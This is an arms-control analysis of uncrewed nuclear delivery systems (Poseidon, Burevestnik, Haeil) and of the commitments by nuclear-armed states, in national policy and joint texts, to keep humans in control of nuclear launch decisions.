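Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. President Putin announced it in March 2018 together with Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He justified both as a response to America's withdrawal from a 1972 treaty that had limited missile defences (Liang and Karamitsu, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, 2025).

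Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives the torpedo's length as 24 metres, its reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gives a length of about 20 metres and a top speed of 60 to 70 knots. These figures deserve some caution because few details have been publicly confirmed, according to Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025).

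On 29 October 2025 Putin said that, for the first time, a submarine had launched a Poseidon and the weapon's reactor had then started and driven it for a while. He also said that nobody could intercept it, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). He gave no distance in the published remarks, so they do not show that Poseidon can cross an ocean.

The outside evidence is better for the submarines than for the torpedo. Nilsen reports that the Khabarovsk, the first of three planned submarines designed to carry Poseidon, left its shipyard for sea trials on 17 August 2026. The navy had expected it in 2020. It can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. Work on a second submarine began in 2025, and Russia is building a base for the weapon in the Pacific. Horowitz mentioned a controversy in spring 2026 over whether Poseidon exists. Russia is unlikely to have built all this for a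 weapon that doesn't exist, but the submarines don't show that the torpedo works.

Poseidon was not yet in service in the summer of 2026. Putin said in July that Russia was still working to finish the project and put the weapon on combat duty, according to *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In October the head of a Russian group that supports the navy said the Khabarovsk would join the fleet soon. The Izvestia experts expected delivery within a year or two and the first duty patrols before 2030.

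Whether the torpedo breaks the uncrewed platform commitment depends less on its speed and range than on where it is kept before launch. It could stay aboard a crewed submarine until someone orders an attack, so the human decision would come before departure, as it does with a missile. At its reported top speed, the torpedo would take three to four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, compared with half an hour for a missile, so a leader would have much longer to regret the order.

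Russia has not said whether it could call back a Poseidon torpedo. This would be difficult because ordinary submarine radio signals penetrate only some tens of metres of seawater, and the slowest long-wave systems reach only a few hundred. A Poseidon at 1,000 metres would be out of reach unless it rose, trailed an antenna or received sound signals. It also couldn't use satellite navigation at that depth, so it would have to navigate on its own.

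A submarine could instead leave the torpedo somewhere in the ocean. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, told Izvestia that Poseidon can wait in one place and start as soon as it receives a signal. If the signal is an order from a person, the human decision comes after the torpedo has left the submarine, and Russia would be keeping the human control commitment. But a live nuclear weapon would be lying far from anyone who could guard it, repair it or switch it off, and a rival's salvage ship might find it. The uncrewed platform commitment is meant to prevent nuclear weapons from being left unattended like this.

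Russia probably intends to keep the torpedoes aboard its submarines. The experts who spoke to Izvestia expected it to build more submarines like the Khabarovsk because at least one has to be on duty at sea at all times. That would be unnecessary if the submarines could leave the torpedoes to wait alone for years. It would also be hard to build a reactor that starts reliably after months in cold seawater without maintenance. But the same torpedo might be able to either stay aboard until launch or wait alone in the sea, and Russia could then switch from one use to the other without outsiders noticing.

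### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, so fuel doesn't limit its range. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, told Putin that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025, or about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. The defence ministry released no footage of the flight, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

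According to The Insider, American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 earlier tests by 2019, of which only two were even partly successful. In August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa test site, which Liang and Karamitsu attribute to a Burevestnik prototype, killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company. Two more people died later, probably of radiation sickness.

After the October flight, Putin announced that testing was complete and ordered preparations for deployment. But by late August 2026, Russia seemed to be preparing for more tests. Two aircraft that track missiles and record test data had arrived at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, along with a radar plane, and ships that had supported earlier tests were sailing to their usual positions. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst, told The Insider that everything seemed to be in place for flights. He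 knew of no radiation detected after previous flights, but he added that detection could depend on the wind, so the lack of it is weak evidence of how well the reactor works.

The missile may also have a permanent base. In September 2024 the researcher Decker Eveleth used commercial satellite images to find a probable launch site about 300 miles north of Moscow, close to a national store of nuclear warheads (Lewis and Eveleth 2024, *Busting the Burevestnik*). If that is right, the missiles would probably be kept on the ground under guard until a person decided to launch them. Gerasimov said the missile had completed all "prescribed" manoeuvres, which suggests that it follows a route loaded in advance. Russia has not said whether anyone could change the route or cancel the attack in flight.

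Burevestnik's endurance could also let Russia launch it in a crisis and have it circle over the Arctic until somebody decided whether to attack. American engineers had a similar idea for Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered missile that the United States cancelled in 1964. There is no public evidence that Russia plans this, and it would be an unattractive option because Burevestnik, unlike a bomber, has no known way to land. If the crisis passed, Russia would have to crash the missile somewhere with its reactor and warhead aboard.

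### Haeil

North Korea says it has an underwater nuclear drone called Haeil ("tsunami"). Almost all the evidence comes from its state media. They reported in March 2023 that one had travelled underwater for more than 59 hours, in ovals and figures of eight, before a test warhead exploded off the country's east coast. A version called Haeil-2 supposedly covered 1,000 kilometres in just over 71 hours that April. State media announced another test in January 2024 but gave no performance figures. They have also said that the drone could leave from any coast or port, or be towed to sea by a ship.

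South Korea's military judged that the 2023 claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated. North Korea has displayed large torpedo-shaped objects and published photographs of explosions at sea, but these do not show that the drone can find a distant harbour or carry a working nuclear warhead.

If the figures are true, Haeil-2 moves at about 14 kilometres an hour, so it would take a day and a half to travel 500 kilometres. A weapon this slow is little use if it is launched after a war has begun. Its owner would be tempted to send it towards an enemy port during a crisis and decide later whether to detonate it. Deciding later would require a reliable way to contact the drone, which North Korea has not described. Its figure-of-eight course suggests a programmed route. It also seems able to operate for only days, so it probably couldn't wait on the seabed for years.

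### Uncrewed bombers and other countries

A nuclear-armed bomber without a crew would be the clearest breach of the promise, but it is also the furthest from existing. The evidence that Russia wants one is weak. The CNAS paper and Horowitz both cite a 2012 Russian news report in which the air force said that it could deploy an uncrewed bomber after 2040, but that statement does not show that Russia had a programme to build one.

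Russia has a large stealthy combat drone, the S-70 Okhotnik, but has not announced a nuclear role for it. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it, and the wreckage fell in territory held by Ukraine. If the drone had carried a nuclear weapon, Russia would have had to choose between letting it fly on and shooting it down, with the warhead falling near Ukrainian forces.

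Both wordings would allow the US Air Force to one day fly the B-21 without a crew on conventional missions. But some of the same aircraft would carry nuclear weapons at other times, and a rival watching an uncrewed B-21 approach could not tell whether it was carrying them.

China displayed large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and the US Navy is developing one called Orca. Neither government has said these vessels are meant to carry nuclear weapons, but neither would be obliged to announce a secret nuclear version if it had one.

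### Testing the two wordings

The table separates the two ways of using Poseidon, since they raise different problems.

| System | Status in late 2026 | When would a human decide to attack? | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon kept aboard a crewed submarine | In development, with its submarine on trials | Before departure | Allowed | Barred |
| Poseidon waiting alone at sea | A Russian expert says it is possible | After departure | Unclear | Barred |
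| Burevestnik | Apparently still in testing | Before departure, unless it circles and waits | Allowed | Barred |
| Haeil | Tests announced, abilities doubtful | Unknown | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Russian uncrewed bomber | An idea from 2012 | Probably after departure | Barred | Barred |
| B-21 with nuclear weapons and no crew | Not planned | Probably after departure | Barred | Barred |

The narrow wording bars only weapons that nobody is known to be building. Poseidon may fall outside it because Poseidon is itself the weapon and is destroyed when its warhead explodes. In 2021, in a note to the CNAS paper, Scharre and Horowitz called the details "murky" and said Poseidon could count as an uncrewed launch platform, depending on its design and intended use. By 2026 Horowitz was describing it as "more a torpedo than a platform". If Russia took the same view, it could make the narrow promise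 and keep every Poseidon it has.

There is a reasonable case that Poseidon is recoverable. If left at sea, it would need maintenance, so Russia would presumably have to collect it from time to time. It would then have gone on patrol armed and come back unused, as most bombers and submarines do. The narrow wording doesn't say whether a vehicle has to be recoverable after an attack or only after a patrol. The drafters could settle this in a sentence, but Russia would have a strong interest in which definition they chose.

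The broad wording covers all six rows but needs a definition of "long". Ballistic missiles fly for about half an hour and ordinary nuclear cruise missiles for a few hours, while Burevestnik reportedly flew for 15 hours. A limit of ten hours would separate the new weapons from the old ones. It would have to apply to the longest time a vehicle can travel, because a Poseidon fired from 200 kilometres offshore could arrive in under two hours.

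Neither wording quite matches the reason for the promise, which is that people should be able to reach a nuclear weapon until someone decides to use it. A third wording could follow that reason by forbidding any nuclear weapon to leave its crew or its guarded base until a human has ordered its use. Russia could then keep Poseidon aboard the Khabarovsk but not leave it on the seabed, and keep Burevestnik at its launch site but not send it up to circle. This would restrict Russia less than the broad wording and cover more of the danger than the narrow one. However, it restricts behaviour instead of hardware, so a state could break it quickly. It would also do nothing about a torpedo that nobody can recall during its three-day journey.

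### What New START covered

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited three kinds of strategic weapon: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could deploy up to 700 of these in total, with up to 1,550 warheads (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020). Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, don't belong to any of the three kinds. Russian officials said that some of their new weapons should not count for that reason, but they accepted that the Avangard glider did, because an ordinary ballistic missile carries it. Vaddi and Acton, in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2020), wrote more cautiously that the treaty's definitions "may not" capture the two nuclear-powered weapons.

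The treaty's drafters had expected new inventions, so Article V let either side raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission and look for a solution, but the other side didn't have to agree to one. Vaddi and Acton thought this too weak and wanted the next treaty to count new kinds of weapon automatically, so that the two sides would negotiate only the practical arrangements.

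The treaty might well have counted an uncrewed bomber. The Congressional Research Service writes that heavy bombers counted because of the nuclear weapons they could carry, and it does not mention a crew. But the treaty would only have included such a bomber in the total, without banning it.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the treaty's main limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no other treaty replaced it that day. That month, Devyatkin (2026) suggested in *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* that a successor could limit Poseidon, Burevestnik and Dark Eagle, an American hypersonic missile.

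The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which binds both Russia and the United States, may restrict one use of Poseidon. It forbids placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, so a Poseidon resting on the bottom in the mid-Atlantic would seem to violate it. But American officials read the treaty as allowing submarines to rest on the bottom, and Russia could argue that the same applies to Poseidon. The treaty would not cover a Poseidon hovering a few metres above the bottom.

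The UN Security Council has ordered North Korea to give up all its nuclear weapons, which would include any carried by Haeil, but the order has had no visible effect.

### Is it easier to ban what nobody has?

Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2021 that a ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms might be easier to agree on than a ban on an existing capability, because no state had deployed any. The Seabed Treaty is one precedent. Nobody had nuclear weapons on the seabed in 1971, so the states that joined gave up only the option of putting them there. Armed forces also defend weapons they already own more fiercely than weapons that are still ideas, partly because careers, factories and bases depend on the existing ones.

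The argument still holds for the narrow wording. As far as public evidence shows, no state would have to scrap anything to make that promise. It could prevent an American or Russian nuclear drone bomber decades from now, which would be worthwhile. It would also be easy for governments to sign, though that is because it doesn't restrict the weapons now under development.

The argument has become weaker for the broad wording. Russia has built a special submarine for Poseidon, started a second and begun work on a base. Putin has publicly praised both weapons. If states wait to agree on a ban until the Khabarovsk carries armed torpedoes on patrol, Russia will have even more to give up.

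Some evidence from 2019, when neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik was in service, also counts against the argument. American officials had begun technical talks with Russia about its new weapons, but Russia's ambassador in Washington replied that Moscow was not interested in expanding New START to include such systems. He said a new treaty covering them would also have to deal with American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. Vaddi and Acton report that Washington would not accept binding limits on missile defences. Russia already had a reason to want the weapons, and that mattered more than the fact that they had not been deployed.

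In 2020, Vaddi and Acton proposed banning nuclear-powered cruise missiles completely, including research and flight tests, because they thought the environmental risks outweighed the small military benefit. They would have let Russia keep nuclear-powered torpedoes but counted them towards its total, with inspections they thought fairly simple to design. Neither proposal depends on whether anyone is aboard. Russia might accept a limit on its number of Poseidons more easily than a principle that it should have none.

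## What has each nuclear-armed state promised on its own?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, or at least endorsed the idea. Israel and North Korea have made no known promise to do so. No state appears to have promised to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms.

*“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, and last reviewed in July 2026, collects the seven statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus". Some of the statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Others also cover the steps that inform the decision, such as assessing a warning, and those that carry it out, such as sending the order. Most are policies that a leader could change without anyone else's approval.

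China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said that humans will stay in control of nuclear launch. In spring 2026 Horowitz counted only these four states as having made a promise, and wrote that they had all said they would not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. That overstates their promise, which still allows a great deal of AI to support the humans in control.

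### The joint paper of 2022

*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, has the widest wording. In it, the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They wrote it for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: these three, Russia and China.

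In the American launch sequence, this would plausibly cover the officers who judge whether sensor data indicate an attack, the commander who briefs the president, and the crews who check the codes. A promise about the decision alone would cover only the president's choice.

The wording is still vague. None of the three governments has published a list of the actions it considers critical, and "involvement" could mean that a person approves each step or only watches it happen. The promise also can't cover everything a missile does, because a missile steers itself after launch and nobody regards that as a breach.

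A working paper is a weak form of diplomatic commitment. Governments submit one to put their position on record, but nobody signs it or checks whether they comply. Any of the three governments could drop the promise without breaking a treaty.

### American policy under two presidents

The Biden administration made a similar promise in October 2022 in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy. The United States would keep a human "in the loop" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The word "terminate", which the joint paper lacks, extends the promise to a president's decision to stop firing after a nuclear war has begun.

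In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch, and he asked China and Russia to match it (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*). Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, called it "long-stated" policy that autonomous systems should not get near a launch decision, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

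A posture review does not bind later presidents, so Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 put the promise in some doubt. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan a formal review of his own and that he thought the public nuclear policy of Trump's first term was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026)). That policy dates from 2018, four years before the "in the loop" sentence, and Colby did not say what would happen to later additions.

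In May 2026, the administration said in its national report to that year's NPT conference that a human would stay "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association is probably right to treat this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy.

The new sentence leaves out the words "all actions critical to". The old wording required a human for every critical action, but without those words, a single human somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough. The drafters may have just wanted a shorter sentence, but a later official could use the difference to justify automating part of the work.

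In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

The policy could change again. In August 2026 the Pentagon was planning to revise its nuclear employment guidance, the instructions on how American forces would use nuclear weapons. The changes the Arms Control Association (2026) describes concern tactical weapons and limited strikes, not human control.

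### What Congress has passed, and what it hasn't

Some members of Congress have tried to turn the policy into law. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and a group of representatives led by Ted Lieu introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch. A spending ban is one of the strongest tools Congress has, because officials who violate it are breaking the law. The bill did not cover early warning. It lapsed without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

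In July 2024, Markey filed a milder proposal with Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Martin Heinrich, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have made the "in the loop" sentence official US policy, with nearly the same wording as the 2022 review (Congressional Record (2024)), and would have covered both informing and executing the president's decisions.

Congress chose narrower language in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The House passed the act by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and President Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The votes are weak evidence of support for section 1638, since they were on the whole act, which covers most of what the Pentagon does.

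The full wording is in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. Under the section, it is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three things to protect: how weapons function, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

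Section 1638 therefore covers the steps after the president's decision but not the steps before it. In the first half of the section, Congress even welcomed AI in early warning networks, though it urged "particular care". The section is written on the assumption that the president will make the decision, but it does not directly require a human to make it.

Section 1638 is broader in one respect than a promise that covers only the decision to launch. It seems to rule out replacing the silo crews with an automatic link, because people would then no longer carry out the president's order.

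Its legal force is modest. Only Congress can repeal it, so it is likely to outlast any one president's policy. But it is a statement of policy that says what "should" happen, and it doesn't ban spending, set a penalty or require reports. AGORA's summary overstates its force by saying it requires positive human actions to "remain intact".

A stronger bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), is now before the Senate. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee. Most of it concerns conventional weapons, but one clause would forbid the Defense Department from using AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of taking "a human" out of the decision-making on actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, including those on nuclear weapons.

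This would be a real prohibition with the wide scope of the 2022 policy. Because it covers outcomes as well as intentions, the department could break it by accident. The phrase "a human" is less clear, because it might forbid replacing any one analyst in a team of 20 or only replacing the last one. The bill will lapse, as Markey's did, if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

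The defence bills for fiscal 2027 look unlikely to settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes several provisions in the House and Senate versions, including a Pentagon report on arms control and a briefing on nuclear and space risks, but none that concerns human control of launch decisions.

### The United Kingdom and France

In June 2022, a month before the joint paper, the British government promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It added that this would hold "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it evidently expected that AI might be used in them. It also encouraged other nuclear states to make similar commitments.

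"At all times" is unusually broad, since it covers weapons in storage and on patrol as well as the moment of decision. "Political control" is vaguer. Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, which, according to the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), "ensures that political control is always maintained". If the phrase means no more than this, it commits Britain to having an elected leader make the decision but doesn't cover any of the other steps. In that case, most of the breadth of Britain's commitment comes from the joint paper.

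The United Kingdom gives up little by keeping this promise. Its submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, according to the same report, so it faces much less pressure to save minutes by automating. The letter of last resort is also consistent with the promise, because a prime minister wrote it and a captain carries it out.

France relies mainly on the joint paper. In its national report for the 2026 NPT conference, France referred to the 2022 commitment in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. This is good evidence that the policy still stands.

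French doctrine is more explicit about who decides. The government's July 2025 strategic review, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), makes nuclear use "the sole responsibility of the President of the Republic". France has offered to discuss with its European partners how its weapons might help protect them, but it will not share the decision. The nuclear part of the review does not address what software may do for the president.

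Both countries' promises are policy, and a new prime minister or president could withdraw them.

### Russia and China

Russia was the last of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states to make such a statement. In its national report for the conference that opened on 27 April 2026, it said it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the country's highest military and political leaders. It called this approach "an absolute constant". *Messages from Moscow* (2026), published in the nuclear policy newsletter Strategic Simplicity, quotes the passage, and its author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it.

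Russia's wording is ambiguous. "The field of nuclear weapons" could cover everything from early warning to launch, which would make it as broad as the joint paper. But "decisive" involvement could mean that people make the important choice and machines do the rest. A general staff that switched on Perimeter in a crisis might well consider its involvement decisive, even if the officers in the bunker had no freedom to refuse. Russia also describes its current practice without quite promising to continue it.

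The Russian government has shown little interest in defining its terms. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It argued that such phrases have no clear definition in international law, although "decisive" has no clear definition there either.

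Russia's report cites its military doctrine and its basic principles on nuclear deterrence, under which the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The current version of those principles, from November 2024, is available in English from the Russia Maritime Studies Institute (2024). President Putin approved it by decree, so a president could also change it by decree.

China took longer than the three Western powers to make a direct statement. It had said at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but experts told GZERO Media that it was still avoiding official statements on AI and nuclear launch as late as September 2024. That November, China and the United States jointly endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

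China has come close to making the same promise on its own, in a white paper on arms control of 27 November 2025. In a passage that the Arms Control Association quotes, the government writes that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The passage doesn't name nuclear weapons, though they are presumably among the relevant systems.

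The nuclear part of the white paper, in the NPT Briefing Book, describes China's nuclear command as "highly centralized", with units acting in strict compliance with the orders of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. It also says that strict laws and reliable technology prevent any accidental or unauthorised launch. It doesn't mention AI or say that each order must come from a person. It reports that China is improving its early warning, command and control, and "rapid response", the areas where automation is most tempting.

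The two passages amount to something like the human control commitment only when read together. China's clearest wording is still the one it agreed with the United States, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### India and Pakistan

In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". That could include decisions to raise the alert level or move warheads, as well as decisions to fire. It doesn't cover the information on which those decisions are based. The promise carries weight because it came from the country's most senior diplomat, but it is not a law.

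Pakistan has been less direct. In its reply to a UN resolution on military AI, it noted that some states had committed themselves to "retaining meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, a principle that it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". Pakistan is not a party to the NPT, and in treaty language "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five that the NPT recognises. Read strictly, Pakistan urged others to make a promise without making one itself. But it would be unfair to read too much into the phrasing, because Pakistan also endorsed the wide wording at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

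### Israel and North Korea

No commitment from Israel or North Korea is publicly known. The Arms Control Association's survey does not include either country, but either may still have made a statement.

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly describe how it would decide to launch them. It could still endorse the principle for all states, as Pakistan did, without admitting that it has nuclear weapons.

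In September 2022, North Korea's parliament adopted a law that runs counter to keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch. The law gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, full command over nuclear weapons. But if an enemy attack endangers the command system, it provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

"Automatically" may mean that officers have standing orders to fire if Kim is dead or out of reach, rather than that a machine would launch the weapons. Such orders would be pre-delegation, which is compatible with the human control commitment. This seems the likelier meaning, since standing orders need much less technology than something like Perimeter. The law may also be meant mainly to deter people from killing Kim. In any case, North Korea has publicly threatened the kind of response that the other states have been promising to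 avoid.

### Comparing the wordings

The table shows which stages of a launch each statement covers. "Unclear" means that a government could reasonably read its own words either way.

| State and statement | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Carrying it out | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 2022 review, 2026 NPT report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy |
| United States: section 1638 | No | Taken for granted | Yes | Law, but only a statement of policy |
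| United Kingdom: 2022 strategy and joint paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy |
| France: 2022 joint paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy |
| Russia: 2026 NPT report | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Policy |
| China: 2024 statement with the US, 2025 white paper | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Policy |
| India: 2026 statement | No | Yes | No | Policy |
| Pakistan: reply to the UN | No | Yes | No | Support for a principle |
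| Israel | None known | None known | None known | None |
| North Korea: 2022 law | No | By the leader, with an exception | No | Law |

These promises differ on whether a state could let software alone assess a warning and tell its leader that missiles are on their way. India could do this without breaking its promise, because a human would still decide whether to launch. The United Kingdom and France would break theirs if they consider the assessment a critical action. The United States would break its 2022 policy but not section 1638.

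A fully automatic version of Perimeter would break the wide promise, because nobody would be involved in carrying out the attack. A government with a narrower promise might argue that its leader had made the decision by switching the system on. The CNAS paper describes the human control commitment as ruling out any automatic trigger, but none of the seven states has used those words.

The broadest promises are policies rather than laws, and the only American law on the subject is narrower than American policy. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, complained in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that there are still "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms". He wants the major nuclear states to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one.

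### Nothing formal on uncrewed platforms

None of the statements in the table requires anyone to be aboard a nuclear-armed bomber, submarine or launcher. Remarks by American officers come closest to such a promise. General Rand's preference for a crewed B-21 was one commander's opinion, and the Air Force's later choice of two pilots was a staffing decision. Neither would stop a later administration from arming a drone with nuclear weapons.

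Schiff's bill covers uncrewed platforms but would not ban nuclear weapons from them. If such a platform lost contact with its operators, the bill would bar its weapons from choosing new targets but would still let them attack targets that a person had already selected. That is the most dangerous case for a nuclear-armed bomber, because the operators might have wanted to call off the attack.

The broad 2022 wording might indirectly restrict uncrewed bombers. If a bomber lost its communications link and software decided whether to continue the attack, no human would be involved in what is surely a critical action. A strict reading would therefore allow nuclear-armed drones but forbid them from continuing an attack on their own.

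The United Kingdom and France could promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms without changing their current practice. British nuclear weapons are all on crewed submarines, and French ones are on crewed submarines and aircraft. France's 2025 review says its nuclear crews "do not train to be ready: they are ready", but this describes the current crews and does not commit France to keeping them.

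## What have states agreed together, and who has refused?

Since 2023, governments have written human control of nuclear launch into several joint texts. None is a treaty, and none includes a way to check compliance. The most widely supported is the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It won 118 votes, none of them from the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. Four of the five voted against it, though three of those four had already promised most of what it called for.

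### A clause that disappeared

In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The draft listed good practices that any government could endorse, including keeping human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had made almost the same promise in their joint paper of 2022.

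The final version came out that November without the nuclear clause. It kept only general advice on military AI, which was to test the systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration does not explain the change. The most likely reason is that the United States wanted many signatures, and nearly all the governments it was asking had no nuclear weapons. The clause required nothing of them, and some may have disliked endorsing a rule about how other countries should use such weapons. Dropping it also changed little, because the nuclear-armed states most likely to sign had already made the promise. It is less likely that the Biden administration had stopped supporting the idea,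 since it repeated the promise several times in 2024.

### Seoul, and then A Coruña

The clause reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 states endorsed in September 2024 at the next summit in the series, in Seoul. The blueprint used the same broad wording as before, calling it especially crucial to keep human control and involvement in all the critical actions. It added that this was without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which probably made it easier for non-nuclear states to endorse.

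Pakistan endorsed the blueprint along with the three Western nuclear powers. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it, and Russia took no part. The blueprint is not binding. It also covers military AI in general, so China's refusal doesn't show that China objected to its sentence on nuclear weapons.

The summit series has since lost support. At the follow-up summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and this time the United States joined China in not signing. American policy on nuclear launch had not changed, but the Trump administration had become much warier of international documents about AI, as its votes at the United Nations showed a few months earlier.

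### Lima, November 2024

Two months after Seoul, China accepted a narrower statement. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed for the first time that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this a big victory for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. China had suspended its arms control talks with Washington that July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

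According to the White House summary, the two leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to ...", words that the UN General Assembly later quoted. They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary had the same content, although the two governments often publish quite different accounts of the same meeting. Neither could therefore later say that the other had invented the statement.

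The sentence covers only the decision, while the Seoul wording also covers the steps that inform it and carry it out. The leaders did not define "human control", set up talks to define it, agree on any way to verify it, or sign anything. "Affirming the need" for something is also a little weaker than promising to do it.

China may have preferred Lima to Seoul because the Lima promise was narrower. It may also have preferred the setting. In Lima it was one of two great powers agreeing on a principle, while in Seoul it would have been one of 60-odd governments endorsing a long document that an American ally had helped to draft. No public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

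Despite its gaps, the Lima statement is the only one of these texts that commits both China and the United States to anything about nuclear weapons. It also gave other governments something to cite, and a year later the General Assembly took note of it and urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations".

### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi have since discussed AI at two summits, but the published accounts do not record them repeating the Lima sentence. The first summit was Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That report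 mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran, which both governments said should keep its commitment not to develop them.

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new name doesn't clarify what the agreements cover, since most of the software in nuclear forces is far from superintelligent.

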